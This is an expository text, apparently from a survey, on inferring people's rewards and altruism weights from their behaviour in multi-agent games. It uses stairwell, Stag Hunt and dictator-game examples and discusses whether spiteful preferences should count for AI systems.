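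*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits the formula to Ng and colleagues, who showed in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal behaviour, and that no other kind of change to the reward has this property under every transition law (set of transition probabilities). According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), more data of the same kind, however rich, does not remove the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, for a fixed transition law and starting point, the behaviour leaves undetermined, apart from shaping, only the rewards for events that never happen when the person behaves as observed.

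An assumption about the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity. If the learner assumes that the resident cares only about the state of the stairs, it gives sweeping itself a value of zero and must conclude that a clean week is worth 2.5. This is half the true value, because the assumption ignores the effort of sweeping.

The ambiguity doesn't affect the learner's predictions as long as the stairwell works in the same way. Suppose the manager hires a cleaner, so that the stairs are clean every week whatever the residents do. The resident who likes clean stairs now sweeps in only 12 per cent of weeks, while the one who enjoys sweeping still sweeps in 88 per cent. A learner that had picked the wrong reward would predict this badly. But with the cleaner at work, the gain from sweeping is just the value of the sweep itself, so the learner can infer from the first resident's 12 per cent that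 a sweep is worth −2 to her. It can then use the earlier record to find that a clean week is worth 5.

### How many kinds of opponent a learner has to see

When other people are involved, changing the transition law isn't enough, because averaging over their behaviour can hide values under any transition law. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) works out how much variation a learner needs to recover one player's payoffs completely. It assumes that the learner knows the discount factor and the distribution of the player's random errors, and that the player's payoffs stay the same while the other players' policies change. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

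Two partners were enough for Ana because the learner wanted only her gain from contributing. It takes more to find out what she gets from other people's actions regardless of her own. Suppose that the resident benefits whenever her neighbour sweeps, whether or not she sweeps too, and that the size of the benefit depends on the state of the stairs:

| | Clean week | Dirty week |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the neighbour sweeps | 5 | 3.5 |
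| Benefit if the neighbour doesn't | 0 | 1 |
| Average if he sweeps in 60% of clean weeks and 80% of dirty ones | 3 | 3 |
| Average if he sweeps in 40% of both | 2 | 2 |
| Average if he sweeps in 50% of both | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Her own sweeping can affect this benefit only by changing whether next week is clean. When the neighbour follows either of the first two policies, clean and dirty weeks bring the same average benefit, so she behaves as she would if the benefit didn't exist. When he sweeps half the time in both kinds of week, clean weeks are worth slightly more and her behaviour changes a little. Some new policies would still hide the benefit. If he swept in 50 per cent of clean weeks and 60 per cent of dirty ones, both averages would be 2.5, because this policy lies halfway between the first two.

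Counting the possibilities gives Liu and Lin's result. Let M be the number of states and B the number of combinations of actions the other players can take. A benefit of this kind consists of MB numbers. It stays hidden under one policy if its averages are equal in all M states, which is M − 1 conditions, so E policies impose (M − 1)E conditions. Adding the same amount to every outcome always meets them and is harmless. To rule out everything else, the learner needs MB − (M − 1)E to be no more than 1, so the number of policies must be at least

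$$E^{*} = \left\lceil \frac{MB-1}{M-1} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With two states and one neighbour who either sweeps or doesn't, this is three.

Liu and Lin prove that this many well-chosen policies are enough if the learner also sees behaviour under two transition laws. When the payoffs are unrestricted, one law is never enough, because shaping makes the same values impossible to distinguish whatever the other players do. If the resident also has two actions, there are eight payoffs to find. Three policies under one law give six independent equations, and a second law adds a seventh, leaving only the harmless constant undetermined. Varying the policies can't replace varying the law, or vice versa. A subsidy that changes how often the neighbour sweeps produces a new policy, but it doesn't produce a new law unless it also changes what sweeping does to the stairs.

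The number of policies grows quickly with the number of other people, unless the learner can assume that their actions affect a person's payoff in some simple way. By Liu and Lin's formulas, a situation with 12 states needs this many:

| Other people, each with two options | Any combination of their actions can matter | Each person adds a separate amount | Each person adds the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
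| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 35 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,117 | 12 | 3 |

Under this restriction, a single transition law can also be enough, though more policies may be necessary. The linear public goods game belongs in the last column if players care only about money, since a token in the pot is worth the same whoever gives it. A tenants' meeting with a quorum does not belong there, because the third person to arrive matters more than the first.

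Different policies can arise by chance, or an experimenter can create them. A learner can also watch the same person in several groups, as Villin and Dimitrakakis propose.

### Identified but not measurable

Even the required number of policies may be of little practical use if they are nearly the same. Suppose the learner sees Ana with one partner who contributes 50 per cent of the time and another who contributes 49 per cent. Her average gain falls from 1 to 0.94 between the two, and her own contribution rate falls from 73.1 to 71.9 per cent. This identifies her payoffs in principle, but the learner must still estimate how much more she gains with a partner who always contributes than with one who never does. The true difference is 6, and estimating it with a standard error of 1 takes about 100,000 decisions with each partner. If the partners contribute 50 and 20 per cent of the time, it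 takes about 110 with each.

Liu and Lin prove a general version of this. Let η measure how far the other players' policies stray from a common baseline, and let σ measure how strongly the least visible combination of payoffs affects behaviour. If the payoffs are identified at all, then

$$\sigma \le \kappa\,\eta^{d}$$

Here κ does not depend on how many policies or transition laws the learner sees, and d is the largest number of other people whose actions matter jointly. The data needed is proportional to 1/σ². If the others' behaviour varies a tenth as much, the learner needs at least about 100 times as much data when each person's action matters separately, and about 10,000 times as much when two people's actions matter jointly.

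Joint effects are harder to see because people randomise independently. Suppose a tenant gets an extra benefit only if two particular neighbours both come to a meeting. If each comes half the time, both come 25 per cent of the time. If each comes 60 per cent of the time, both come 36 per cent of the time. Separate effects of the two neighbours could explain 10 points of that 11-point increase, and only the remaining point shows that the benefit depends on both coming. More transition laws can't make up for this, since they change what actions lead to and not how often the two neighbours come.

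Liu and Lin examined how serious the problem is in real data, using American Airlines' decisions to fly routes between large US cities from 2016 to 2019, with Southwest as the rival. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, leaving only about 100 without it. They tried five ways of organising the data, and in three of them Southwest's behaviour differed between groups of routes and periods no more than chance would produce.

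In the main analysis, the equations determined 42 of 48 independent combinations of payoffs in principle. But the most precisely estimated combination that depended on Southwest had a 95 per cent confidence interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed choices covered a range of only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information. Liu and Lin offer this figure as a benchmark, not as a count of additional routes. A model in which American ignores Southwest altogether also fitted the data, but with an interval this wide, that fit is no evidence that American does ignore Southwest.

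These figures may be too favourable because Liu and Lin compared short routes with long ones and earlier periods with later ones, and these groups may differ in what American wants as well as in what Southwest does. Similarly, a learner might compare residents of two buildings to observe people with different neighbours. If the two groups value clean stairs differently, combining their records does not identify anyone's values.

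Conventional methods can also understate the uncertainty in the estimated values, because they treat the other players' estimated policies as exact. In Liu and Lin's simulations with two rivals and 500 markets, 95 per cent intervals calculated this way contained the true value as little as 78 per cent of the time.

### What a single equilibrium leaves open

When the data can't single out one reward function, a learner can report all the ones that fit. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this feasible set as all the rewards under which the observed strategies are a Nash equilibrium in every state. For people who don't randomise, they give an explicit formula:

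$$R_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = V_i(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_i(s')] - A_i(s,\mathbf{a})$$

The bold **a** stands for everyone's actions together. V is an arbitrary function of the state, and the terms containing it have the same form as potential shaping. The penalty A can be zero or any positive number, and it applies only when person i departs from the equilibrium and everyone else keeps to it. As printed, the formula is too restrictive because it constrains the rewards for outcomes in which other people depart. Freihaut and Ramponi's definition and example both leave these rewards unconstrained.

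In the Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters each choose stag or hare, and catching a stag takes both of them. An observer who always sees both hunt stag learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. The table gives one hunter's true payoffs and two alternatives that fit the same observation.

| Outcome | True payoff | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
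| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| She hunts stag, the other hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| She hunts hare, the other stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

If the other hunter switches to hare, the real hunter switches too, because she gets 1 from hunting hare and 0 from hunting stag alone. Under both alternatives, she would keep hunting stag alone. A learner that chose either of them would mistake a person who cooperates only with cooperators for one who cooperates whatever others do.

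This is worse than the corresponding problem for people who act alone. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that all optimal ways of behaving have the same value for a person acting alone, whereas different equilibria of a game can have very different values. They consider keeping only the rewards that fit every equilibrium of the true game. That would rule out both alternatives in the table, because the true game also has an equilibrium in which both people hunt hare. But an observer sees only the equilibrium that people play, and finding even one equilibrium in such games is computationally intractable in general.

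Their guarantee also concerns behaviour more than values. They judge a recovered reward by its Nash gap, which is the most anyone could gain in the true game by deviating from the equilibrium that the reward implies. The number of samples they need grows with the number of joint actions, and ten people with two options each have 1,024 joint actions in every state.

### What noisy play adds

The observer learns so little in the Stag Hunt because nobody ever hunts hare. With entropy regularisation, we assume instead that people maximise their average payoff plus a bonus for being unpredictable. They then play the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of the last section, in which everyone takes every action some of the time.

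Freihaut and Ramponi apply it to the same hunt. In their example, one hunter has β = 0.5 and hunts stag 78 per cent of the time, while the other has β = 1 and hunts stag 89 per cent of the time. Suppose that the learner knows both values of β and that the hunters have the same payoffs. Let g be what a hunter gains by choosing stag when the other does, and l what she loses by it when the other hunts hare. The noisy-choice rule then gives

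$$0.89g-0.11l=\frac{\ln(0.78/0.22)}{0.5}\approx 2.5,\qquad 0.78g-0.22l=\ln\frac{0.89}{0.11}\approx 2.1$$

The solution is g ≈ 3 and l ≈ 1, which matches the true payoffs and rules out both alternatives. The two equations differ only because the hunters make errors at different rates, so each faces a partner with a different policy. If their error rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and the averaging problem would return.

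The learner has still inferred only how a hunter responds to her partner. Adding 9 to her payoffs for the two outcomes in which the partner hunts hare leaves g and l unchanged, but she then gets 10 if both hunt hare and only 3 if both hunt stag. Her behaviour in a single hunt can't show which of these outcomes she prefers, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the learned values to help the hunters.

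Freihaut and Ramponi adopt entropy regularisation partly to guarantee a single equilibrium. It does so in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but not in all games, since the volunteer's dilemma in the last section had three quantal response equilibria.

The strongest results are for zero-sum games. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take logarithms of the choice probabilities, which turns the equilibrium conditions into linear equations in the payoffs. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations. Two players with five actions each therefore provide 8 equations, too few to determine the 25 payoffs, so Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. The weights are then unique if and only if d of the equations are independent, which in this example requires d to be at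 most 8.

When this condition fails, they report a set of weights instead of a single estimate. With more data, this set shrinks towards the set of all weights that fit within a chosen size limit, rather than towards a single point. Reporting the whole set is more honest than picking one of its members, though a wide set may be of little use for predicting what people would do elsewhere.

In a zero-sum game, both players' choices provide evidence about the same payoffs. In most other situations, the neighbour's choices reflect his own values, not the resident's, so each person's payoffs must be inferred from that person's m − 1 equations alone.

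Freihaut and Ramponi also show that a learner can recover the rewards of a zero-sum game, up to a constant, if each reward is the sum of one part that depends on a player's own action and another that depends on the opponent's. But this assumption excludes much of the strategic behaviour that a learner might be used to study. Ana's payoffs don't take this form, because her gain from contributing depends on what her partner does.

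All these calculations require the learner to know β. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that QRE behaviour depends only on the payoffs multiplied by β. Ana's gains of 4 and −2 at β = 1 produce the same choices as gains of 8 and −4 at β = 0.5, so the learner can't distinguish a careful person with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake. Virk and colleagues resolve this by fixing the overall size of the payoffs in advance. If they fix it wrongly, their estimate of the noise is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features are still right. An altruism weight would therefore still be correct, because it compares a person's concern for others with concern for herself. A comparison of how much Ana and Ben care about the project might be wrong, since their values of β may differ.

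Predicting behaviour may not require knowing the exact payoffs. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only to find a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses, but shows that observing a single fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even for this. Ana and Ben, for instance, behave identically with the partner who contributes half the time but quite differently with the one who contributes 20 per cent of the time.

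### When different people act alike

So far the learner has been trying to recover one person's payoffs. In a population, people with different values may all act the same way because of what they expect from one another. Economists call this pooling. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) analyses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which this happens. In the paper's illustration, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Selfish players care only about these amounts. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 when both cooperate.

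If a conditional cooperator thinks that her partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating brings her 6p on average and defecting brings 5p + (1 − p), so cooperating is at least as good when p is 1/2 or more. Nobody can see a stranger's type, and selfish players always defect, so p can't exceed the share of conditional cooperators in the population. If that share is below one half, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. A population with 40 per cent conditional cooperators then produces the same record as one with none. A larger share doesn't guarantee cooperation, because universal defection is an equilibrium at any share. Even if nine people in ten are conditional cooperators, they may all defect because they expect each other to.

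Random errors can make the two types distinguishable, but only if errors are common, so the people who reason most carefully would reveal the least about their values. Under quantal response equilibrium with β = 1, if 40 per cent of players are conditional cooperators, they would cooperate about 40 per cent of the time and selfish players about 22 per cent. At β = 5, when errors are rarer, the rates would be 0.72 and 0.65 per cent, and reliably telling a conditional cooperator from a selfish player would take more than 100,000 decisions from each person.

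Ao and Wu then let each player act through an AI agent, which the other player can see. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while the alternative leaves its user free to choose. A conditional cooperator using the alternative will cooperate with someone using the moral AI, because she gets 6 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, whereas a selfish player will defect and take the 5. When 40 per cent of players are conditional cooperators, 70 per cent of them choose the moral AI in equilibrium, and no selfish player does. About 31 per cent of all actions are then cooperative, compared with none before. A learner that inferred values separately from behaviour before and after the AI agents were introduced would infer that the technology had made people kinder, although their values had not changed.

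Values do change later in the model, in the opposite direction. Selfish players earn more by exploiting the users of the moral AI, and Ao and Wu assume that the more profitable type spreads. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth, where nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again. An observer of that final state could not tell that a sixth of the population would still cooperate with a partner they could trust.

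Selfish players and conditional cooperators can also pool on cooperation. If players can refuse to deal with anyone who isn't using the moral AI, there is an equilibrium in which both types adopt it and everybody cooperates. The selfish players adopt it because they would otherwise lose the chance to trade. As long as others can refuse them, they behave identically to the conditional cooperators.

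## Separating self-interest from concern for others

A learner may recover a person's payoffs exactly without identifying what she wants for herself. A resident may value a clean stairwell because she likes it or because her neighbour does. The difference matters if he moves out, or if someone wants to use the learned values to help them both.

Villin and Dimitrakakis split each person's reward into two parts. In a group of n people, person i's full reward is

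$$R_i = r_i(s,a_i) + \lambda_i\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} r_j(s,a_j)}{n-1}$$

Here rᵢ is her own reward, which leaves out any concern for others, and λᵢ is her altruism weight. At λ = 0 she is selfish, at λ = 1 she values the others' average reward as much as her own, and at λ = −1 she values their loss as much as her own gain. If everyone has a weight of −1, the full rewards add up to zero and the game is pure conflict. If everyone has a weight of n − 1, they all have the same full reward and act as a team.

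### Why the two parts look alike

In the version of the stairwell example where only the resident sweeps, sweeping lowers her utility by 2 now and makes the stairs clean next week, a benefit she discounts by a factor of 0.8. Suppose she values a clean week at v, and her neighbour, who never sweeps because of a bad back, values it at 5. Her gain from sweeping is 0.8(v + 5λ) − 2. The table shows how often three different residents sweep under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, first with this neighbour and then with one who doesn't care about the stairs.

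| Resident | v | λ | Neighbour values clean stairs at 5 | Neighbour doesn't care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps for herself | 5 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Sweeps for both | 2.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 50% |
| Sweeps for him | 0 | 1 | 88% | 12% |

With the first neighbour all three behave identically, and only a change of neighbour separates them.

In this model, the neighbour's reward depends only on the state of the stairs and his own action, so the resident's action this week cannot change his reward this week. Her concern for him affects her choices only through next week's stairs, and her own liking for clean stairs affects them in the same way. A learner that observes her with one neighbour can therefore infer only the sum of the two motives.

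### What a change of company reveals

The table makes the problem look easier than it is, because the learner knows how much each neighbour values clean stairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a result for a learner that has to infer everybody's rewards and altruism weights together. They assume that people play a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the noisy equilibrium of the earlier sections, and that the learner knows β. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities gives

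$$\frac{\ln \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\beta} = r_i(s,a) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\bar r_k(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')] - V_i(s)$$

where r̄ₖ is the average reward that person k gets in state s, and V is the value of being in a state.

If a learner has the wrong value for agent i's altruism weight λᵢ, it can still match her observed choices by adjusting another term in the equation, such as her own reward, the others' rewards or the values of the states. When it observes her in two groups, the same adjustment has to work in both. By the theorem, this is impossible if her two sets of companions behave differently enough to change what her actions lead to. If that condition holds for every agent, the learner can recover each altruism weight exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant. If there is one more agent than a group holds, three groups can be enough, because each can leave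 out a different agent, so that every agent appears in at least two.

One transition law can be enough to identify payoffs here because a person's own reward depends only on the state and her own action, so changing her companions has much the same effect as changing the transition law. For the unrestricted payoffs in the last section, one transition law was never enough, because of potential shaping.

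Besides its stated condition, the theorem requires the average rewards of Ana's companions to differ between states, which the proof assumes without saying so. If her companions get the same reward whatever happens, her altruism weight never affects her behaviour, and no choice of groups will reveal it. The proof also rules out the possible adjustments one at a time, then asserts the stronger claim that no combination of them would work.

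The assumptions about people are more restrictive. These assume that everyone knows everyone else's own rewards, which is plausible for a family or a long-standing team but not for strangers. They also assume that each person has the same altruism weight towards all companions, so the model cannot represent someone who is kind to her friends and cold to everyone else.

The model also has to compare one person's reward with another's, which economists call the interpersonal comparison of utility. It does so by assuming that all agents have the same β and that each cares equally about all companions. If neither assumption holds, the data can't separate how much one person cares about another from how much the other has at stake. For example, if Ana and Ben each give the other a weight of 0.5, their behaviour also fits weights of 0.25 for Ana and 1 for Ben, provided that Ben's own reward is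 twice as large and his β half as large.

### Two ways to estimate the weights

Villin and Dimitrakakis give two Bayesian methods that can both combine records from several groups. The direct method proposes everyone's own rewards and altruism weights, computes the QRE that each group would then play, and calculates how probable the recorded actions are in that equilibrium. It averages over a range of β values because β is unknown in practice.

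The second method first infers which policies could plausibly have produced each group's record. It then measures how close those policies come to being good responses to one another under each proposed reward, and gives the reward a weight proportional to exp(−cΔ), where Δ is the shortfall and c sets how close to optimal people are assumed to be. One measure of the shortfall is the most that anyone could gain by changing policy. The other, which worked much better, compares each person's policy with the noisy-choice response to the others' behaviour. On this second measure, if the resident sweeps 88 per cent of the time, a reward that predicts 88 per cent has a shortfall of zero for that state, and one that predicts 50 per cent has a shortfall of about 0.33.

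The two-step method takes much less computing because it starts with behaviour and never has to solve for an equilibrium. In the main benchmark it took 384 seconds on average, against 6,200 for the direct method. It also accepts whichever equilibrium people are playing, an advantage the paper does not discuss. Villin and Dimitrakakis treat the QRE for a given reward as unique, but the volunteer's dilemma had three, and the direct method might compute a different one from the one people are playing.

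### The simulations

The main benchmark used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents played in the four possible groups of three, with altruism weights drawn from −5 to 5. Every method received 200 records of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four. The table gives the errors in the altruism weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

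| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step, comparing with noisy responses | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Two-step, using the largest gain from a change | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Seeing several groups made a large difference for the best method but hardly any for the direct method. Since one group should not generally be enough to identify the weights, the direct method probably relied heavily on prior assumptions about rewards. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards nearly flat, both methods performed poorly, and their estimates of people's own rewards became no better than guesses. The direct method also did less well in four-player games, where more data made it worse.

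These errors are squared, which makes the estimates look more accurate than they are. If random guessing means picking a weight anywhere from −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 means missing the true weight by about 0.6. That is accurate enough to tell a devoted altruist from someone who wants to harm others, but not to tell a selfish person from one who gives others half the weight she gives herself.

The second test was a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs at a time cook and deliver tomato soup. Of the three chefs, one got a reward for deliveries, one for cooking and one for both. All were slightly spiteful, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0. The learner received 1,000 records, either from one pair or from all three. An AI partner then took one chef's place and pursued that chef's inferred reward plus a chosen weight times the remaining chef's inferred reward.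 Villin and Dimitrakakis measured how far the remaining chef's results differed from those with a partner that knew the true rewards, and averaged the difference over the whole range of altruism settings.

This partner-value error was 0.025 for the two-step method with all three pairs, 0.330 for the same method with one pair, and 0.450 for MAMQL, a rival method also given data from only one pair. The fairest comparison is between the first two, because MAMQL differed from the three-pair version in both method and data. Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning the chefs' own rewards, for which the error fell from 0.225 to 0.016. The altruism error also fell, from 0.076 to 0.008, but if random guessing is interpreted the same way as before, even an error of 0.008 corresponds to missing the true weight by about 0.26, which is as wide as the whole range of weights the chefs could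 have.

With MAMQL, raising the AI's altruism setting did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made him worse off. An example with a more spiteful chef shows how this can happen. A clear cooking pot is worth 1 to him and 6 to his colleague, and his altruism weight is −0.5. His full reward for a clear pot is 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, so he blocks the pot. A learner that mistakes this full reward for his own reward infers that a clear pot is worth −2 to him. If an AI with altruism setting λ then replaces the colleague, its reward for a clear pot is 6 − 2λ. It keeps the pot clear at λ = 1, but at λ = 4 it blocks the pot, trying to help him, and he loses the 1 he would have got from cooking. With correctly separated rewards, the AI's reward for a clear pot would be 6 + λ, and it would keep the pot clear at both settings.

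The demonstrators were all programs, not people. They followed a QRE, had fixed altruism weights and knew one another's rewards, exactly as the model assumes. The results show that the method can separate self-interest from concern for others when the two combine as the model assumes, but not whether they combine that way in people. The best evidence on that question comes from experiments in which the other person can't do anything.

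### Giving when nobody can respond

In a dictator game, one person divides money between herself and a stranger, who has no say. Her choice therefore doesn't depend on what she expects others to do, which removes the main source of error discussed in the earlier sections. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) gave 176 students a series of such decisions and varied how much a token was worth to each person. For each point the stranger received, the student sometimes gave up three points and sometimes a third of a point.

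Only three students seriously violated the consistency conditions of revealed preference, whereas 78 per cent of simulated students choosing at random on the eight main decisions would have violated them. About 23 per cent of the real students kept everything. Another 14 per cent always equalised the two payoffs, and 6 per cent gave each token to whoever would get more from it. The rest came close to one of these patterns without matching it.

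The linear model can describe the first and last of these groups, with altruism weights (λ) of 0 and 1, but not the students who equalised. Given 40 tokens worth 1 point each to her and 3 to the stranger, such a student gives away 10, and both end up with 30 points. With the values reversed, she gives away 30, and both again end up with 30. Under the linear model, she would divide the tokens only if she didn't mind who got them, which requires λ = 1/3 in the first case and λ = 3 in the second. Her apparent altruism rises ninefold because she gives up more of her own points for each point the stranger receives.

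Andreoni and Miller therefore fitted a curved utility function to the less exact groups:

$$U=\left(a\,\pi_s^{\,q}+(1-a)\,\pi_o^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}$$

Here π_s and π_o are the student's and the stranger's payoffs, a measures selfishness, and a lower q means more concern for balance between the payoffs. For the students who came closest to equalising payoffs, a was 0.654 and q was −0.35. When payoffs are equal, these students value a point for the stranger at about 0.53 of a point for themselves. This value rises to about 2.3 when they have three times as much as the stranger, and falls to about 0.12 when the stranger has three times as much as they do. A single λ would average these values over the situations the students happened to be in.

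In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) inferred motives from a wider range of dictator-game choices. The 73 students chose between pairs of allocations, with each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5, and also predicted one another's choices. The preferred equation had separate terms for a person's own payoff, the other's payoff, being behind ("envy") and being ahead ("guilt"). On average, students put a weight of 0.68 on their own payoff and 0.05 on the other person's, and about a third put a negative weight on the other person's payoff.

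The headline result, that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's, is fragile. It is the average ratio for only 30 people, excluding everyone with a negative weight, and a few people who put very little weight on the stranger's payoff can greatly raise such an average. The same 30 people put an average of 0.755 of their total weight on their own payoff, which corresponds to a ratio of about three to one.

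The search for the best equation is also weaker evidence against a simple altruism weight than it appears. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 equations, and the plain linear model came 273rd. But their score penalized the seven-parameter equation for only seven parameters, although they fitted all seven separately for each student. If the penalty counted every student's parameters, an equation with just an altruism weight and one exponent would beat the seven-parameter equation.

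The students' predictions are evidence against the assumption that people know one another's rewards. Before seeing any choices, they expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead. The choosers actually minded being ahead more, with average weights of 0.26 on guilt and 0.02 on envy.

### Do the weights carry over to games?

To predict behaviour in a group from choices in a dictator game, a learner first has to decide whether the weight on others' payoffs applies to each other person or is shared among them. In the four-person public goods game, contributing becomes worthwhile at a weight of 0.5 if the weight applies to each person and 1.5 if it is shared. A student who cares about a stranger's payoff as much as her own has a weight of 1, so she would contribute everything in the first case and nothing in the second. Andreoni and Miller in effect shared the weight when they tested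 their estimates on public goods experiments, but the dictator game has only one recipient, so its data fit both assumptions equally well.

Their predictions roughly matched contributions in the first round and on average over all rounds. In the last round, people gave less than predicted, even though strategic reasons for giving disappear then and the round should be the closest match to a dictator game. People may have learned by then that giving costs them money, or they may have been responding to others who gave little, as conditional cooperators do.

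Andreoni and Miller's estimates also predicted cooperation between 6 and 22 per cent of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners, and the observed rate was 20 per cent. The range is wide because the estimates implied that one large group was exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Each experiment in these comparisons used different people, so the averages could agree even if the students who give as dictators are not the ones who cooperate in games. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence on whether one person's weight carries over from one experiment to another.

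Dictator games don't remove every outside influence either. Students in this experiment gave away 23 per cent of the money when a token was worth the same to both sides. Two other studies, which took extra steps to keep the dictators anonymous, found averages of 9 and 15 per cent. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that many students in their experiment may have been more generous because they could meet the same person again with the roles reversed. A student could also have been punishing an earlier slight, which would make her altruism weight look more negative than it is.

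### Reciprocity as an end or a tactic

A fixed altruism weight cannot describe a person who is generous to people who treat her well and hostile to people who don't. The economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a model in 2002 that can. It gives a person the utility

$$U=(1-w)\,\pi_{\text{own}}+w\,\pi_{\text{other}}$$

where w takes one value when she is ahead and another when she is behind, and drops by an amount θ if the other person has misbehaved. The linear model is the special case in which w never changes, with λ = w/(1 − w). From their own experiments, Charness and Rabin concluded that people withdraw their willingness to make sacrifices for those who refuse to make them, and sometimes punish unfair behaviour.

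Reciprocity is a particular problem for the method of observing people in different groups, because that method assumes the weight λ stays the same across groups. Suppose the resident values a clean week at 2.5 and has two successive neighbours, who each value it at 5. She gives the first, who is considerate, a weight of 0.5, and the second, who is rude, a weight of 0 because she resents him. She sweeps 88 per cent of the time for the first and 50 per cent for the second. A learner that assumes her weight is 0.5 in both cases will wrongly conclude that the rude neighbour doesn't care about clean stairs, because it has no other way to explain the difference.

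Adding θ to the model would fix the prediction without showing what the resident wants. She may want rude people to get less, whatever follows from it. Or she may withdraw her help to make the neighbour behave better, like the selfish player who cooperates in repeated play to keep others cooperating. If withdrawing help is only a tactic, she values considerate behaviour in future and should be just as happy if a polite letter from the landlord secured it. But if she wants rude people to get less for its own sake, the letter would leave her dissatisfied, because the neighbour would have lost nothing for his rudeness. She would also still want to withhold her help if he were moving out tomorrow and would never find out.

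Costly punishment has no tactical benefit in a single anonymous encounter, so it is some evidence that people value punishment as an end. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most people live among neighbours and colleagues they will meet again, and they may bring a habit that works there into a laboratory where it doesn't. Whether such a habit counts as a value depends partly on what the learned reward is for. A learner that only has to predict behaviour can treat the habit as a value, but for a system meant to act in someone's interest, the better test is whether that person would keep the habit after seeing that it had no effect.

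Envy raises the same difficulty. In one session, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens a student and a stranger would get and let the student choose what each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. When the student had 10 tokens and the stranger had 130, lowering the value from 10 cents to 6 cost the student 40 cents and the stranger $5.20. Eight of the 34 students lowered the value at least once, mostly when they were behind, although nobody could respond and there was nothing to gain. A linear learner would infer an altruism weight of about −0.08 for a student who chose 6 cents, which implies mild spite. But a few students also lowered the value when they were ahead. The same learner would need a weight of about −13 to explain that, whereas a dislike of inequality explains both choices.

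### Whether spite should count

Once a learner has separated the two parts of a person's reward, someone has to decide what to do with a negative altruism weight. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a preference-based utilitarianism, argued in 1977 that antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice should not count towards the social good. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Stuart Russell has cautiously endorsed this exclusion for AI systems.

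The altruism-weight model illustrates the case for separating self-interest from concern for others. Suppose a system serves three people by adding up their full rewards. Two are selfish, and the third, Ana, has a weight of −1. Her full reward subtracts half of each of the others' rewards, so the total contains all of her own reward but only half of each of theirs. Being spiteful has doubled her influence relative to each of the others. Setting her weight to zero restores equal treatment.

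One objection is that excluding spiteful preferences on moral grounds makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent, because he otherwise lets people's own preferences determine what is good for them. His appeal to goodwill answers this objection only for those who accept goodwill as the foundation of morality. The exclusion also gives no weight to the misery a spiteful person may feel when others do well.

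A more practical objection is that excluding antisocial preferences requires a learner to know people's motives. Harsanyi would exclude envy, but a concern for fairness is not antisocial, and the student who shrank both payoffs might have acted from either. Someone who punishes free riders also puts a negative weight on their payoffs while she does it. If she punishes as a tactic to defend cooperation, a system can disregard the punishment and still count her interest in the cooperation. But a system that mistook her for a sadist might also stop her from punishing, and the cooperation could collapse.

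The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any preferences about what other people should get, including kind ones, because counting them gives some people's interests extra weight. This happens in the same sum if Ana's altruism weight is 1 instead of −1. The total then contains her own reward once and each of the others' rewards one and a half times. A system that excludes only spite therefore gives the least weight to the interests of the most generous person in the group. Adding up only people's own rewards would avoid this, but it would also disregard Ana's wish to put the others first.

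## Choosing situations that reveal more

Ana, who gains 4 from contributing if her partner does too and loses 2 if he doesn't, is indistinguishable from Ben, who gains 1 either way, when their partners contribute half the time. If a learner can choose the partner, a few decisions may be enough to tell them apart. Suppose the person is Ben, and the learner wants the data to favour Ben over Ana by about 100 to 1. Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, it needs this many decisions on average:

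| How often the partner contributes | Ana contributes | Ben contributes | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 73% | No number is enough |
| 20% | 31% | 73% | 12 |
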